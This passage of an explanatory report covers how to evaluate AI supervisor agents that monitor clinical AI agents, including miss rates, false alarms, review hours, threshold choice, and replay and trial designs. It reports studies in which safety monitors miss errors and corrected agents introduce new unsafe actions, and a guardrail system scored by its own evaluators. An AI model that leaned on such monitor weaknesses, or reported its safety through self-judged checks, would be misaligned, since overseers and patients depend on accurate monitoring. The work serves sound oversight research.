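| All unsafe actions | 5 of 50 | 35 of 150 | 40 of 200 (20%) |

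The supervisor misses 35% of omissions and 10% of other errors. If the clinical agent's next version made 120 omissions and 80 other errors, the supervisor would miss about 50 of the 200, and its sensitivity would fall from 80% to 75% even though the supervisor itself had not changed. Someone who had only the overall figure would probably look for a fault in the supervisor rather than in the clinical agent.

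Counts matter because percentages make results from small samples look more reliable than they are. For example, if a supervisor misses 4 of 20 severe omissions and 1 of 30 other severe errors, the 95% intervals for the miss rates are about 6% to 44% and 0.1% to 17%, so chance could explain the difference. Reporting only the rates, 20% and 3%, would make the supervisor look clearly weaker on omissions.

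The random audit found too few misses to fill in this table. If one of its 3 misses was severe, the estimate would be 16 severe misses, with an interval from 1 to 88. Since the supervisor caught 45 severe actions, its sensitivity to severe errors could then be anywhere from about 34% to 98%. The hospital has to get the breakdown from simulated and planted cases, reported separately from the audit, or by reading every passed action of the riskiest kinds. It should also describe each severe miss in a sentence or two, such as "Passed a doubled spironolactone dose with no potassium result for seven months," because a cardiologist can learn more from that than from a miss rate.

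## Measuring false alarms, inappropriate blocks and review workload

A supervisor may miss few unsafe actions only because it flags many safe ones, which takes up clinicians' time and makes patients wait. Hospitals often report this burden as one number, such as the share of alerts that clinicians override, but that number does not separate false alarms, inappropriate blocks and correct but unnecessary flags.

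### Wrong flags, stopped orders and flags nobody needed

Suppose the man with heart failure had a potassium of 4.4 mmol/L last week and a repeat test is booked, but the supervisor misreads the date and attaches a warning to his spironolactone order. The order goes ahead, but a pharmacist spends four minutes finding that nothing is wrong and may take the next warning a little less seriously. If the supervisor had returned the order to the clinical agent for revision, no clinician would have lost time, but the agent might have ordered an unnecessary blood test.

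An inappropriate block can do far more harm. Suppose a woman has suspected sepsis, and her clinical agent drafts an order for an intravenous antibiotic. Her record lists a penicillin allergy, entered after a mild rash in childhood, and the antibiotic belongs to a related class that she has since taken twice without trouble. The supervisor blocks the order and escalates it to a pharmacist, who can't review it for 90 minutes. In a table of four outcomes, her delayed antibiotic and his needless warning each count as one false alarm.

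A flag can also be correct but useless. If a nurse has noticed the seven-month-old potassium result and the cardiologist has already canceled the order, the pharmacist who opens the flag has nothing to do, but the flag still counts as a catch. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a hospital alert with a similar fault. The alert reminds physicians to verify a new patient's home medications, and it fires if a physician opens the task before the pharmacists have finished their part.

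To separate these costs, reviewers can record whether the supervisor stopped the action, for how long, and whether somebody had already dealt with the problem. The invented hospital's 454 flags might divide like this:

| Type of flag | Number |
|---|---:|
| Correct, problem still open | 120 |
| Correct, somebody had already dealt with it | 40 |
| False alarm, action went ahead with a warning | 200 |
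| False alarm, stopped a non-urgent action | 82 |
| False alarm, stopped an urgent action | 12 |

The supervisor inappropriately blocked 94 of 9,800 safe actions, or about 1%, but the rate may be higher for urgent actions. For example, if 300 of the safe actions were urgent and the supervisor blocked 12 of them, the rate would be 4% for urgent actions and 0.9% for the rest. A higher rate is plausible because urgent orders tend to involve abnormal results and powerful drugs, which are what a supervisor looks for. The report should give a separate rate for urgent actions and the length of each delay. It should measure the delay until the patient gets the treatment, not until the reviewer clears the order, because a four-minute review can delay treatment by six hours if the drug misses a scheduled round.

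A randomized trial with human prescribers shows how a block can succeed on its main measure and still harm patients. The trial tested a nearly "hard stop" alert on orders that combined warfarin, a blood thinner, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. According to Penn Medicine, where the trial took place, orders from nearly 2,000 clinicians generated 342 alerts. Prescribers did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes after 57.2% of the hard stops, compared with 13.5% of alerts in the control group. This measure counted every abandoned order as a success, so it could not reveal whether a block had delayed treatment. The review board ended the trial after about six months because the hard stop had delayed treatment for four patients. More than one in a hundred hard stops led to such a delay, since only some of the 342 alerts were hard stops.

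### How often a flag is right

In the earlier formula for precision, the share of actions correctly flagged is sensitivity × *p*, where *p* is the prevalence, and the share wrongly flagged is (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*). Dividing the first by the second gives a form that is easier to work with:

correct flags / false alarms = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [sensitivity / (1 − specificity)]

The first bracket is the odds, before the supervisor sees an action, that it is unsafe. The second is how many times more likely the supervisor is to flag an unsafe action than a safe one. For the example supervisor, that ratio is 0.80 / 0.03, or about 27. At 2% prevalence there are 49 safe actions for each unsafe one, so dividing the ratio by 49 gives about 0.54 correct flags for each false alarm. Precision is therefore 0.54 / 1.54, or about 35%.

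The same arithmetic explains the estimate in Ghafouri's fault-injection study that 25% of the strongest judge's warnings would be right if 1% of runs were faulty, and 63% if 5% were. These figures are consistent with the results for Gemma 3 27B, which flagged 85% of faulty runs and about 2.6% of correct ones, a ratio of about 33.

| Prevalence of unsafe actions | Precision, example supervisor | Precision, Gemma 3 27B |
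|---|---:|---:|
| 0.5% | 12% | 14% |
| 1% | 21% | 25% |
| 2% | 35% | 40% |
| 5% | 58% | 63% |
| 20% | 87% | 89% |

The judge's column is probably optimistic, because it assumes that the judge would catch natural errors as often as planted ones.

Precision therefore falls when the clinical agent improves. If a new version of the agent halves the unsafe actions to 100 in 10,000, the same supervisor makes 80 correct flags and 297 false alarms. Precision drops from 35% to 21%, and the number of flags falls by only 17%. A hospital that tracked only precision might wrongly conclude that the supervisor had become worse.

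### From flags to hours

If a clinician takes four minutes to review each flag, the example's 454 flags take 1,816 minutes (about 30 hours), or about 11 minutes for each of the 160 unsafe actions found. By comparison, having clinicians read all 10,000 actions at the same speed would take 667 hours, or 200 minutes for each of the 200 unsafe actions. If somebody had already dealt with 40 of the 160, the hospital needed only the other 120 catches, and each of those took about 15 minutes of review.

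The four minutes per review is an assumption, and all the estimates here scale with it. In the Sentinel study, clinicians typically graded a reading in under half a minute, but reviewing a dose change for a patient with failing kidneys could easily take ten minutes. Evaluators should time real reviews, including the phone calls.

### Review time and edits in the guardrailed AMIE study

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) measured how long physicians took to review a medical AI's work in simulated consultations. It did not test a supervisor agent as a replacement for physician review. The AI, guardrailed AMIE (g-AMIE), is a version of Google's research system for medical conversations. It interviewed patient actors by text in 60 scenarios, and a built-in checking agent screened each reply to keep out individual medical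 advice. g-AMIE then wrote a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, along with a draft message to the patient. A primary care physician edited these documents and either approved the message or asked for a follow-up consultation.

Reviewing a case took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier AMIE study. The saving is useful, but it comes from comparing two separate studies. If a full consultation took 20 minutes, a review would still take 12, and 454 reviews would take about 91 hours instead of 30.

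The overseers approved g-AMIE's message in 93.3% of scenarios, sometimes after editing it. They saw a clinically significant reason to edit about 40% of the sections they reviewed across g-AMIE and the groups of human clinicians who did the same interviews for comparison.

It isn't clear that the edits helped. Independent physicians judged that editing improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in only 4 of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. They rated the overseers' decisions favorably in half the scenarios, so the 93.3% approval rate is weak evidence that approval was right. Vedadi and colleagues suspect that standards developed for human-written notes may not suit AI-written ones, and this mismatch could have hidden some of the benefit.

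*Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* (Stutz and Harris, 2025), Google's summary of the work, reports that g-AMIE's wordy notes lengthened the reviews and that the overseers found the task mentally demanding. A supervisor's written explanations could have the same effect. If they add one minute of reading to each flag, reviewers at the invented hospital will need another seven and a half hours.

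### Queues, nights and weekends

Total review hours don't show how long a patient waits when an action is blocked. The invented hospital's agent proposes 200 actions a day, so its reviewers get about nine flags, or 36 minutes of work, and flags rarely queue at that rate.

They do queue when one reviewer covers many sites. Suppose a hospital group sends all its flags to a single pharmacist. If flags arrive at random and reading times vary widely around four minutes, a standard result from queueing theory gives:

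average wait before reading = average reading time × *b* / (1 − *b*)

where *b* is the share of the pharmacist's time that the flags take up.

| Flags per hour | Share of time busy | Average wait | Flags waiting over 15 minutes |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 9 | 60% | 6 minutes | 13% |
| 12 | 80% | 16 minutes | 38% |
| 14 | 93% | 56 minutes | 73% |

An increase from 12 to 14 flags an hour more than triples the average wait. With the example's prevalence and sensitivity, a fall in specificity from 97% to about 96.2% would cause that increase in flags. Reading urgent blocks first shortens the wait for those patients but lengthens it for others.

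Vedadi and colleagues describe this problem in a deployed service. Mo is an AI chat service run by the health platform Alan, and a general practitioner must rate each of its replies within 15 minutes. They point out that such arrangements can grow only as fast as the supply of available clinicians.

Outside working hours, the wait depends on staffing. If flags arrive evenly around the clock and reviewers work from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. on weekdays, about 70% of flags arrive when no reviewer is working. An order that the supervisor blocks just after 6 p.m. on Friday waits until Monday morning, almost 62 hours later. An on-call pharmacist could cover these hours, but on a typical weeknight she would get about five flags, about two of them correct, and she would lose much more than four minutes each time one woke her.

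The evaluation plan should state who answers review requests at night and what happens to each type of order if nobody does. A reminder about a clinic visit can reasonably go out with a warning, but a tenfold overdose should not. Results should include the longest waits for urgent actions as well as the average, because a few fast daytime reviews can lower the average.

### When most alerts are false

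Clinicians who see too many unhelpful alerts may stop reading them, which researchers call alert fatigue. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) examined the drug-allergy alerts that prescribers received at one Alabama hospital in 2023. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of the 101,492 alerts, which averaged about 278 a day. These were conventional rule-based alerts about human prescribing, not flags from an AI supervisor.

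Many of the overrides were probably reasonable. In 70% of alerts the patient had received the drug before, and in 52% they had received it after staff recorded the allergy. Worryingly, though, prescribers overrode 98.5% of alerts even when the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening, almost the same rate as for milder reactions. Physicians told Masud and colleagues informally that they often expect a false alert and pick a meaningless reason to dismiss it.

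In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study, staff described reading an alert properly at first and later clicking it away by habit. Clinicians interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* said that false alerts had made them lose trust in the system. In the same study, staff who govern alerts said that safety leaders worried more about an alert failing to fire than about having too many, which helps explain why hospitals keep adding them.

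Monitoring devices have a similar record. The scoping review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* found mainly negative effects of alerts in 30 of 48 studies. In some cases, staff switched the alarms off.

Clinicians do act on some alerts. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies, almost all of which reported better prescribing. How forcefully the system intervenes also seems to matter. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54.2%, and reminders stopped 1.0%. The hospital chose the alert level by type of problem, so forcefulness may not explain the whole difference. Still, a supervisor that only sends reminders may have little effect, however accurate it is.

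Override rates are a poor measure of false alarms. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, clinicians overrode 59.6% of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. The most common reason was that they would repeat the measurement, which is a sensible response to a correct alert. Evaluators should use reference labels to decide which flags were wrong, and record overrides separately.

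No study described here measures how quickly clinicians would tire of an AI supervisor, but a hospital can calculate the possible loss. If clinicians act on 90% of the example's 160 correct flags, the hospital stops 144 unsafe actions, but if they act on only half, it stops 80. If a more sensitive supervisor correctly flagged 180, clinicians would have to act on at least 80% of those flags to match the 144. Comparing the share of correct flags that clinicians act on in the first and twelfth weeks of use would show whether attention is fading.

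### Setting the flag threshold with fixed hours

Many supervisors can give each action a risk score, and the hospital chooses the score above which the supervisor flags an action. Lowering that threshold catches more unsafe actions but creates more review work. The table compares the present setting, the more sensitive version from the discussion of pass marks, and a new strict setting, assuming each flag takes four minutes to review.

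| Setting | Unsafe actions missed | False alarms | All flags | Hours | Minutes per unsafe action found |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Strict | 80 | 80 | 200 | 13 | 7 |
| Present | 40 | 294 | 454 | 30 | 11 |
| Sensitive | 20 | 1,000 | 1,180 | 79 | 26 |
| Flag everything | 0 | 9,800 | 10,000 | 667 | 200 |

The last column understates the review time needed to catch each additional unsafe action at the sensitive setting, because it averages the new catches with the easy ones. Moving from the present setting to the sensitive one adds 726 flags and finds 20 more unsafe actions, or about 145 minutes of review for each additional unsafe action.

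Suppose the reviewers have 40 hours for every 10,000 actions, enough to read 600 flags. At the sensitive setting, they can read only about half of the 1,180 flags. If they read them in random order and nobody acts on the rest, they find about 92 unsafe actions. At the present setting, they would have found all 160 that the supervisor flagged. Lowering the threshold until there are more flags than the reviewers can read makes patients less safe, even though the supervisor's measured sensitivity goes up.

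Reading the highest-scoring cases first would avoid most of this loss if the scores are informative, which needs checking. Ghafouri asked the judges for the probability that an action was unsafe, but many gave high numbers with a verdict of safe, apparently reporting their confidence in the verdict instead.

A practical rule is to choose the most sensitive setting whose flags take up no more than about 80% of the available review hours, which leaves room for busy days. Here the limit is 32 hours, or 480 flags, and the present setting is within it. The hospital should choose the setting on the tuning set and confirm it on the final test set. It can also set a lower flagging threshold for potassium orders than for appointment reminders and divide the review hours between them.

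When review hours are fixed, a more accurate supervisor finds more errors. *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support* shows this for hospital readmissions. Two models of different accuracy sent roughly the same number of patients to a provider with limited time, but the more accurate model identified many more of the patients who would be readmitted.

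### Net benefit

Net benefit combines correct flags and false alarms in one figure:

net benefit = correct flags / *N* − (false alarms / *N*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

*N* is the number of actions, and *t* is the threshold probability, the lowest chance of being unsafe at which a clinician would consider an action worth flagging. *A machine learning approach to predict intravenous immunoglobulin resistance in Kawasaki disease* uses the same formula for treatment decisions and calls this threshold subjective. The threshold is lower when people worry more about the disease and higher when they worry more about the treatment.

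If a missed failure is *w* times as bad as a false alarm, *t* is 1 / (1 + *w*), as in the discussion of pass marks, and *t* / (1 − *t*) is 1/*w*. For example, when *w* is 19, *t* is 5% and 19 false alarms cancel out one catch. The table gives net benefit multiplied by 10,000, so each entry is the number of unsafe actions caught minus 1/*w* times the number of false alarms.

| Setting | *w* = 3 | *w* = 19 | *w* = 49 |
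|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flag nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Strict | 93 | 116 | 118 |
| Present | 62 | 145 | 154 |
| Sensitive | −153 | 127 | 160 |
| Flag everything | −3,067 | −316 | 0 |

The rows for flagging nothing and flagging everything are the usual comparisons. *Validation of the Toronto recurrence inference using machine-learning for post-transplant hepatocellular carcinoma*, a study of liver cancer after transplantation, counts a model as useful only at thresholds where it beats both. The present setting beats both at all three weights, and it is the best setting for any weight between about 5 and 35. The strict setting is best at a weight of 3, and the sensitive setting is best at 49.

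The weight *w* expresses how much delay and interruption people will accept to prevent one unsafe action, so testing can't determine it. A pharmacist who reads the flags may choose a lower weight than a patient who takes the drugs. The hospital should involve patients in agreeing on a range of weights before anyone sees the results. If one setting performs best across the whole range, people don't need to agree on a single weight to choose that setting.

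The basic formula gives every false alarm the same weight. Suppose clinicians consider each of the 12 blocked urgent actions as bad as a missed failure. At *w* = 49, those 12 lower the score about twice as much as the other 282 false alarms combined, and the present setting's score falls from 154 to 142. If the 40 flags that nobody needed also stop counting as catches, the score drops further, to 102.

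The formula also assumes that somebody reads every flag. *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models* (Singh, Shah and Vickers) provides a method for calculating net benefit when resources are limited. In the example where reviewers have 40 hours and read flags in random order, the sensitive setting's score at *w* = 49 drops from 160 to about 81, below the present setting's 154.

### Ranking the flags that are probably false

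Even at a well-chosen threshold, reviewers have to decide which flags to open first. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, preprint, October 2026) proposes a method that ranks alarms by how likely they are to be false, and tests it on safety monitors for general software agents, not medical ones. Between 39.4% and 57.9% of those monitors' alarms were raised on safe runs.

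The monitors' risk scores did not help much in finding false alarms. The main test had 510 alarms, of which 239 were false. Of the 27 alarms that the monitors scored as least risky, 12 were false, while a random sample of 27 would have contained about 13.

The new method starts with a pool of unlabeled alarms and, for each test setting, 40 runs that are known to be safe and that the monitor passed. It trains a model to pick out the alarms that most resemble safe runs. Safe runs that the monitor passed differ from safe runs it flagged, so a simple comparison would mostly reproduce the monitor's mistakes. To correct for this, the method shifts the known safe examples toward the alarms and does not treat every alarm as unsafe during training. On average, 22.67 of its top 27 alarms were false, compared with 17 for the best of eight existing methods.

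Yan and colleagues intend the ranking only to set the order of human review. They warn that a high-ranked alarm is "not certified safe", and they leave the monitor's decisions in force. About 4 of those top 27 alarms were genuine, as were 39 of the top 104. In a larger test of 4,054 alarms, the top 5% contained 94 false alarms and about 109 genuine ones. A hospital that automatically dismissed the alarms ranked most likely to be false could therefore release more unsafe orders than safe ones.

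How a hospital should use such a ranking depends on whether its flags block orders or only warn about them. If flags block orders, reviewers should read the probable false alarms first, because this releases safe treatment sooner and the unsafe orders stay blocked while they wait. If flags only warn, reviewers should start with the flags most likely to be genuine errors, because those orders are still going ahead. Blocked urgent orders, such as the antibiotic for suspected sepsis, should be reviewed first whatever their rank.

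## Testing what the supervisor adds, with and without it

A supervisor that detects errors well may still add little safety if existing checks catch the same errors or clinicians ignore its flags. It can also introduce errors, because the clinical agent may make a different mistake when it rewrites an order that the supervisor sent back.

### Overlap with existing rules

Suppose the hospital in the example already uses rules to check every action for problems such as excessive doses and drug interactions. With labels for all 10,000 actions, it can compare the rules' flags with the supervisor's.

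| | Unsafe actions | Safe actions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both flag | 90 | 49 |
| Only the rules flag | 20 | 49 |
| Only the supervisor flags | 70 | 245 |
| Neither flags | 20 | 9,457 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 |

The rules catch 110 unsafe actions and the supervisor catches 160, including 90 that the rules also catch. The supervisor therefore adds 70 catches. It also adds 245 false alarms, because the rules already raise 49 of its 294. That makes 315 extra reviews, or 4.5 per extra catch. At four minutes each, the reviews take 21 hours, or 18 minutes for each extra unsafe action found. The earlier figure of 11 minutes included the 90 unsafe actions that the rules already catch.

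The supervisor's sensitivity doesn't determine how much its catches overlap with the rules' catches. With the same 80% sensitivity, the supervisor could add as few as 50 catches if it caught everything the rules catch, or as many as 90 if it caught everything they miss. The overlap can also differ by severity. If the rules catch 40 of the 45 severe unsafe actions that the supervisor flags, the supervisor adds only 5 of them.

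The 90 shared catches outnumber the 40 flags in the earlier breakdown that somebody had already dealt with. Even when a rule has flagged an order, nobody may have acted on it by the time the supervisor's flag arrives.

Clinicians could instead spend the 315 reviews on randomly chosen actions that the rules passed. Of these 9,792 actions, 90 are unsafe, so the clinicians would find about 3. The supervisor's 70 is far better, but random review is a weak baseline. If 60 of the 90 unsafe actions were among 1,200 drug orders, a pharmacist who reviewed 315 of those orders at random would find about 16. A new rule might do even better. For instance, if 25 of the supervisor's 70 extra catches are orders without a recent potassium result, a simple date check could catch those 25.

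Counting the extra catches takes much less labeling than estimating sensitivity. Clinicians need to label only the 315 actions that the supervisor alone flagged, plus a few others for blinding. At seven minutes each, the 315 take about 37 hours. Clinicians would find the 70 extra catches this way, but not the 20 unsafe actions that both checks missed.

The supervisor's 70 additional catches improve safety only if someone acts on them, and the extra alarms may make clinicians less attentive to the existing ones. Suppose clinicians used to act on 90% of the rules' 110 correct flags, which stopped 99 unsafe actions. If they now act on 70% of the 180 correct flags from both checks, they stop 126, a gain of 27 instead of 70. At 55%, they stop 99, so the supervisor gives them more alarms to review without stopping any more unsafe actions.

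### Replaying the same cases

The table lists the three main ways to measure the supervisor's effect on care, ordered from the weakest to the strongest evidence that it benefits patients.

| Design | Can show | Cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of identical cases | Whether the supervisor changes what the agent does, including any new errors | Whether clinicians act on flags or real patients benefit |
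| Shadow mode | Which live errors the supervisor flags that rules and staff miss | What would happen after a flag |
| Randomized trial | The effect on care and workload and, in a large enough trial, on patients' health | Rare harms, unless the trial is enormous |

In a replay, the clinical agent works through the same simulated cases twice, once with the supervisor and once without. The existing rules stay on in both runs. Clinicians who don't know which run they are reading then label whether an unsafe action would have reached the patient. The results for 400 cases might look like this:

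| | Unsafe with the supervisor | Safe with the supervisor | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unsafe without it | 22 | 38 | 60 |
| Safe without it | 10 | 330 | 340 |
| Total | 32 | 368 | 400 |

Unsafe cases fall from 15% to 8%. McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain the difference. It ignores the 352 cases with the same result in both runs and uses only the 48 that changed. If the supervisor made no difference, each of those 48 would be as likely to get worse as to get better, like a coin toss. With *b* cases that became safe and *c* that became unsafe, the test statistic is

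(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

Here the statistic is (38 − 10)² / 48, or about 16.3. Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so chance is a poor explanation for this result. When few cases change, evaluators should calculate the coin-toss probability exactly. For example, if 7 cases had become safe and 1 unsafe, the p-value would be 0.07, which is weak evidence. The test also assumes that cases are independent, so a replay with several cases per patient needs an adjustment for clustering.

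Evaluators should read the 10 cases that became unsafe, because the supervisor may have caused the errors. Some may also be due to chance, since an LLM-based agent can make different choices in two identical runs. Evaluators can check this by running the agent a second time without the supervisor. If about 10 safe cases become unsafe in that run too, the supervisor probably didn't cause the errors. Evaluators can also reduce chance variation by freezing each run when the supervisor flags it and restarting from that point.

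### When a correction brings a new error

*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* used a frozen replay to test what corrections do. An LLM judge looked for the first serious error in each AI system's run, and the researchers restarted four copies of each run in a sample from that point. One copy received no feedback. Another received only a message that its decision had been rejected. The other two received an explanation of the problem, the right action and the reason for it, one in a structured form and the other in ordinary prose. The researchers then followed each copy through its next two decision points. Reviewers with clinical backgrounds rated 150 of these events without knowing which copy had received which feedback.

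| Feedback after the error | Original error resolved | New potentially unsafe problem within two decision points |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 24.0% | 16.0% |
| Rejection without explanation | 24.8% | 19.7% |
| Structured correction | 73.6% | 30.2% |

Rejecting the decision without explanation resolved almost no more errors than saying nothing. Such a rejection may still keep a dangerous order from reaching the patient, but it doesn't help the agent find a better one. The format of the explanation made little difference, and the prose version resolved 72.6% of errors.

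The explanations also led to new problems. Compared with no feedback, structured corrections resolved about 50 more errors per 100 events, but new, potentially unsafe problems followed in about 14 more events per 100. Only 39.6% of the corrected runs ended with the error resolved, a defensible decision and no new unsafe problem. The size of the increase in new problems is uncertain. Compared with rejection alone, it was 10.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.9 to 19.1.

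The reviewers thought that only 9% of the corrections introduced a risk of their own. The researchers suspect that new problems arose because the agents kept following a correction after the evidence had changed. Suppose a supervisor rightly tells an agent to start a potassium supplement after a result of 3.1 mmol/L. Two days later the result is 5.2, but the agent continues the supplement because of the earlier correction. Some of the data fit this explanation. Claims that the current evidence didn't support made up 21% of the new problems after a structured correction and 13% after a bare rejection.

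The experiment simulated supervision rather than testing a working supervisor. A language model wrote the corrections from the judge's description of each error, and the judge knew the patient's final diagnosis, which a live supervisor would not know. The reviewers confirmed the original error in only 84 of the 150 events, so many corrections may have targeted acceptable decisions. But the increase in new problems was about the same, 11 points, in the 84 confirmed events.

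The comparison also depends on who labels the outcomes. In the study's teaching cases, the LLM judge found new unsafe problems after 68.2% of structured corrections and 67.9% of runs without feedback, so by its labels the corrections did no extra harm there. In the hospital cases, it found them after 45.1% of structured corrections and 28.6% of runs without feedback. But the judge labeled 50.0% of all decisions potentially unsafe, while the reviewers labeled only 23.5% unsafe, so its labels are a weak basis for this comparison.

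If these rates held in the invented hospital and the supervisor returned its 70 extra catches with explanations, the agent would repair about 35 more errors than it would without feedback and create about 10 more new problems. The 245 extra false alarms could matter more. If the agent turned one in seven of those safe orders into an unsafe one, it would create 35 new errors and cancel the 35 extra repairs, although the supervisor would also review the revised orders and might catch some of the new errors. A replay should therefore include safe orders that the supervisor wrongly flags and follow every case for several decisions after the correction.

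Human clinicians can also carry bad advice into a patient's care. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* cites the Kenyan study by Agweyu and colleagues, in which 67 of the 115 harmful AI recommendations ended up in the final clinical documentation.

### What each layer of checking adds

*CareGuardAI* (Nasarian, Neog and colleagues, 2026) reports a safety rate of 99.6% for a system that checks an AI's answers to patients' questions. A small model first sorts the question by risk and writes safety instructions. GPT-4o-mini then drafts an answer, and two evaluator agents score the draft from 1 to 5, one for clinical risk and one for invented claims. The system releases the answer if both scores are 2 or lower. Otherwise it rewrites the answer up to three times and, if that fails, blocks it.

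The 99.6% means that 448 of 450 answers to deliberately unsafe requests scored 2 or lower for clinical risk. The researchers don't report this figure for GPT-4o-mini without the guardrail. The closest comparison is the share of answers on the same benchmark that met both thresholds, which was 99.8% with the guardrail and 86.7% without it. The 99.6% and 99.8% can't come from the same set of answers, because 99.8% of 450 is 449, and 449 answers can't meet both thresholds if only 448 meet the one for clinical risk.

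The scoring is a bigger problem. The system rewrites or blocks answers until its own evaluators accept them, and the researchers then used those evaluators' scores to measure safety, so a result near 100% was almost guaranteed. No clinician checked the answers. When a pregnant woman asked about aspirin, GPT-4o-mini advised her to consult her healthcare provider and mentioned that doctors may recommend low doses for women at risk of preeclampsia. One evaluator gave this answer a risk score of 4, though many doctors would probably find it acceptable.

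Most of the 13-point gain probably came from the instructions that GPT-4o-mini received before it wrote anything, because checking the answers rarely changed them. Only 1.1% of the 450 requests, about five, led to a rewrite, and the system blocked 0.2%. Chance differences between runs may also explain some of the gain. A hospital could copy the instructions into its clinical agent without buying a supervisor. Nasarian and colleagues acknowledge that their system may be too cautious with low-risk questions, but they don't report how often it blocked or weakened good answers to ordinary questions.

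Removing one layer at a time shows more directly what each contributes. Kim and colleagues did this with the three tiers of agents in Tiered Agentic Oversight. On a benchmark of unethical or unsafe medical requests, the safety score fell when they removed any tier, and it fell most without the first. The number of agents may explain part of the difference, because the first tier had three agents and the last had one. But when every agent played the same tier's role, the system also did best with first-tier roles and worst with third-tier roles. The full system beat these single-tier versions by more than 3.2%.

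Putting the strongest models in the first tier worked almost as well as using them in all three. That makes sense, because cases the first tier settles never reach the later tiers. A hospital that can afford only one strong model should probably use it in the first tier.

More reviewers don't always help. On a multiple-choice test about physical and mental health, a single model working alone scored 90.8%. Tiered Agentic Oversight scored 92.0%, but with a reported uncertainty of 2.1 points, so its lead could be chance. The other five multi-agent methods in the comparison, including majority voting and debate between models, scored between 85.2% and 89.1%. In all these tests, the agents answered benchmark questions and did not review a separate clinical agent. Language models scored the responses to the unsafe requests.

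Ghafouri's combination of LLM judges and a rule-based checker caught 97% of planted errors, while a single judge with the full trajectory caught about 85% on average. This suggests that layers help, but the combined figure doesn't show how many errors only the judges caught, which a hospital that already has good rules needs to know. Many of the planted errors were also of kinds that the checker is built to detect. The test can't measure the checker's false alarms either, because only runs that had passed the checker could serve as correct originals.

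### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the hospital can track each order that the supervisor would have flagged and see whether a rule, a nurse or a pharmacist stopped it anyway. This produces an overlap table for real patients that includes the errors people caught, whereas a replay can only simulate how people would have responded.

The time of each catch matters. Suppose the supervisor silently flags a doubled spironolactone dose at 9 a.m., the patient takes it at noon, and a pharmacist cancels the order at 4 p.m. A table without times would show that both caught the error, even though only the supervisor's flag came early enough to prevent the dose.

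Nobody sees the supervisor's flags in shadow mode, so a shadow-mode test can't measure how many flags clinicians would dismiss, how long a block would delay treatment, or whether the agent's revised orders would be any better. Counting every error flagged in shadow mode as prevented therefore gives only an upper bound on what flagging would have added in practice.

The hospital also needs a plan for silent flags on dangerous errors, such as a tenfold overdose. A clinician outside the patient's care team can receive the most serious flags as they occur and step in when needed. The evaluators should report the cases where this clinician steps in separately, because nobody can know whether the pharmacist would have caught the error later.

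### Randomizing patients, clinicians or clinics

Only a randomized trial can show whether care improves when people and agents respond to the flags. A hospital can randomize individual patients, the clinicians who treat them, or whole clinics. Randomizing patients requires the fewest cases, but it makes the supervisor most likely to affect care in the control arm.

This spillover can hide part of the supervisor's benefit. A pharmacist who sees repeated flags about old potassium results will start checking the dates for every patient, including those in the control arm. If she then catches 20 of the 70 unsafe actions that only the supervisor would otherwise have caught, the measured benefit falls from 70 to 50. The clinical agent can also spread the effect if it stores corrections in a memory that both arms share. Spillover can also exaggerate the benefit, because a pharmacist who spends 21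 extra hours on the supervisor's flags has less time for control patients, whose care may get worse.

Randomizing clinicians prevents some of this, but colleagues talk to each other and patients see more than one of them. Randomizing clinics separates the arms best but requires a much larger trial. In the invented hospital, 90 of every 10,000 actions are unsafe and get past the rules, and a perfectly obeyed supervisor would reduce that to 20. If all actions were independent, a trial would need about 1,750 actions per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level. To allow for clustering, the table multiplies that number by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, the factor used earlier for the Mayo Clinic study, using assumed values for the correlation *ρ*.

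| Unit randomized | Actions per unit | Correlation within a unit | Actions needed per arm | Units per arm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Patient | 5 | 0.1 | 2,400 | 490 |
| Clinician | 500 | 0.01 | 10,500 | 21 |
| Clinic | 5,000 | 0.005 | 45,400 | 9 |

Nine clinics per arm is also few enough for one unusually good clinic to distort the result.

These numbers are for unsafe actions that reach patients. If one in 20 of those actions causes harm, a trial with harm as its outcome would need about 35,000 independent actions per arm, before adjusting for clustering.

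A trial is more informative if the supervisor also runs silently in the control arm, where people can't see its flags. Evaluators can then compare how many of the unsafe orders it flagged reached patients in each arm. Clinicians also have less to label, because they can read the flagged actions and a random sample of the rest instead of everything.

### The Kenyan trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a randomized trial in routine care of a tool that checked the work of human clinicians rather than a medical AI. The tool was a later version of the GPT-4o assistant used at Penda Health, and the trial took place in 16 of the company's clinics in and around Nairobi.

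The clinicians were clinical officers, who complete a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. As an officer typed notes, the tool read them and showed green for no issues, yellow for minor issues or red for critical concerns. It showed its advice alongside the color but could not block anything. The study's statistician randomized 103 officers, 52 to work with the tool and 51 without it. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April 22 and July 16, 2025.

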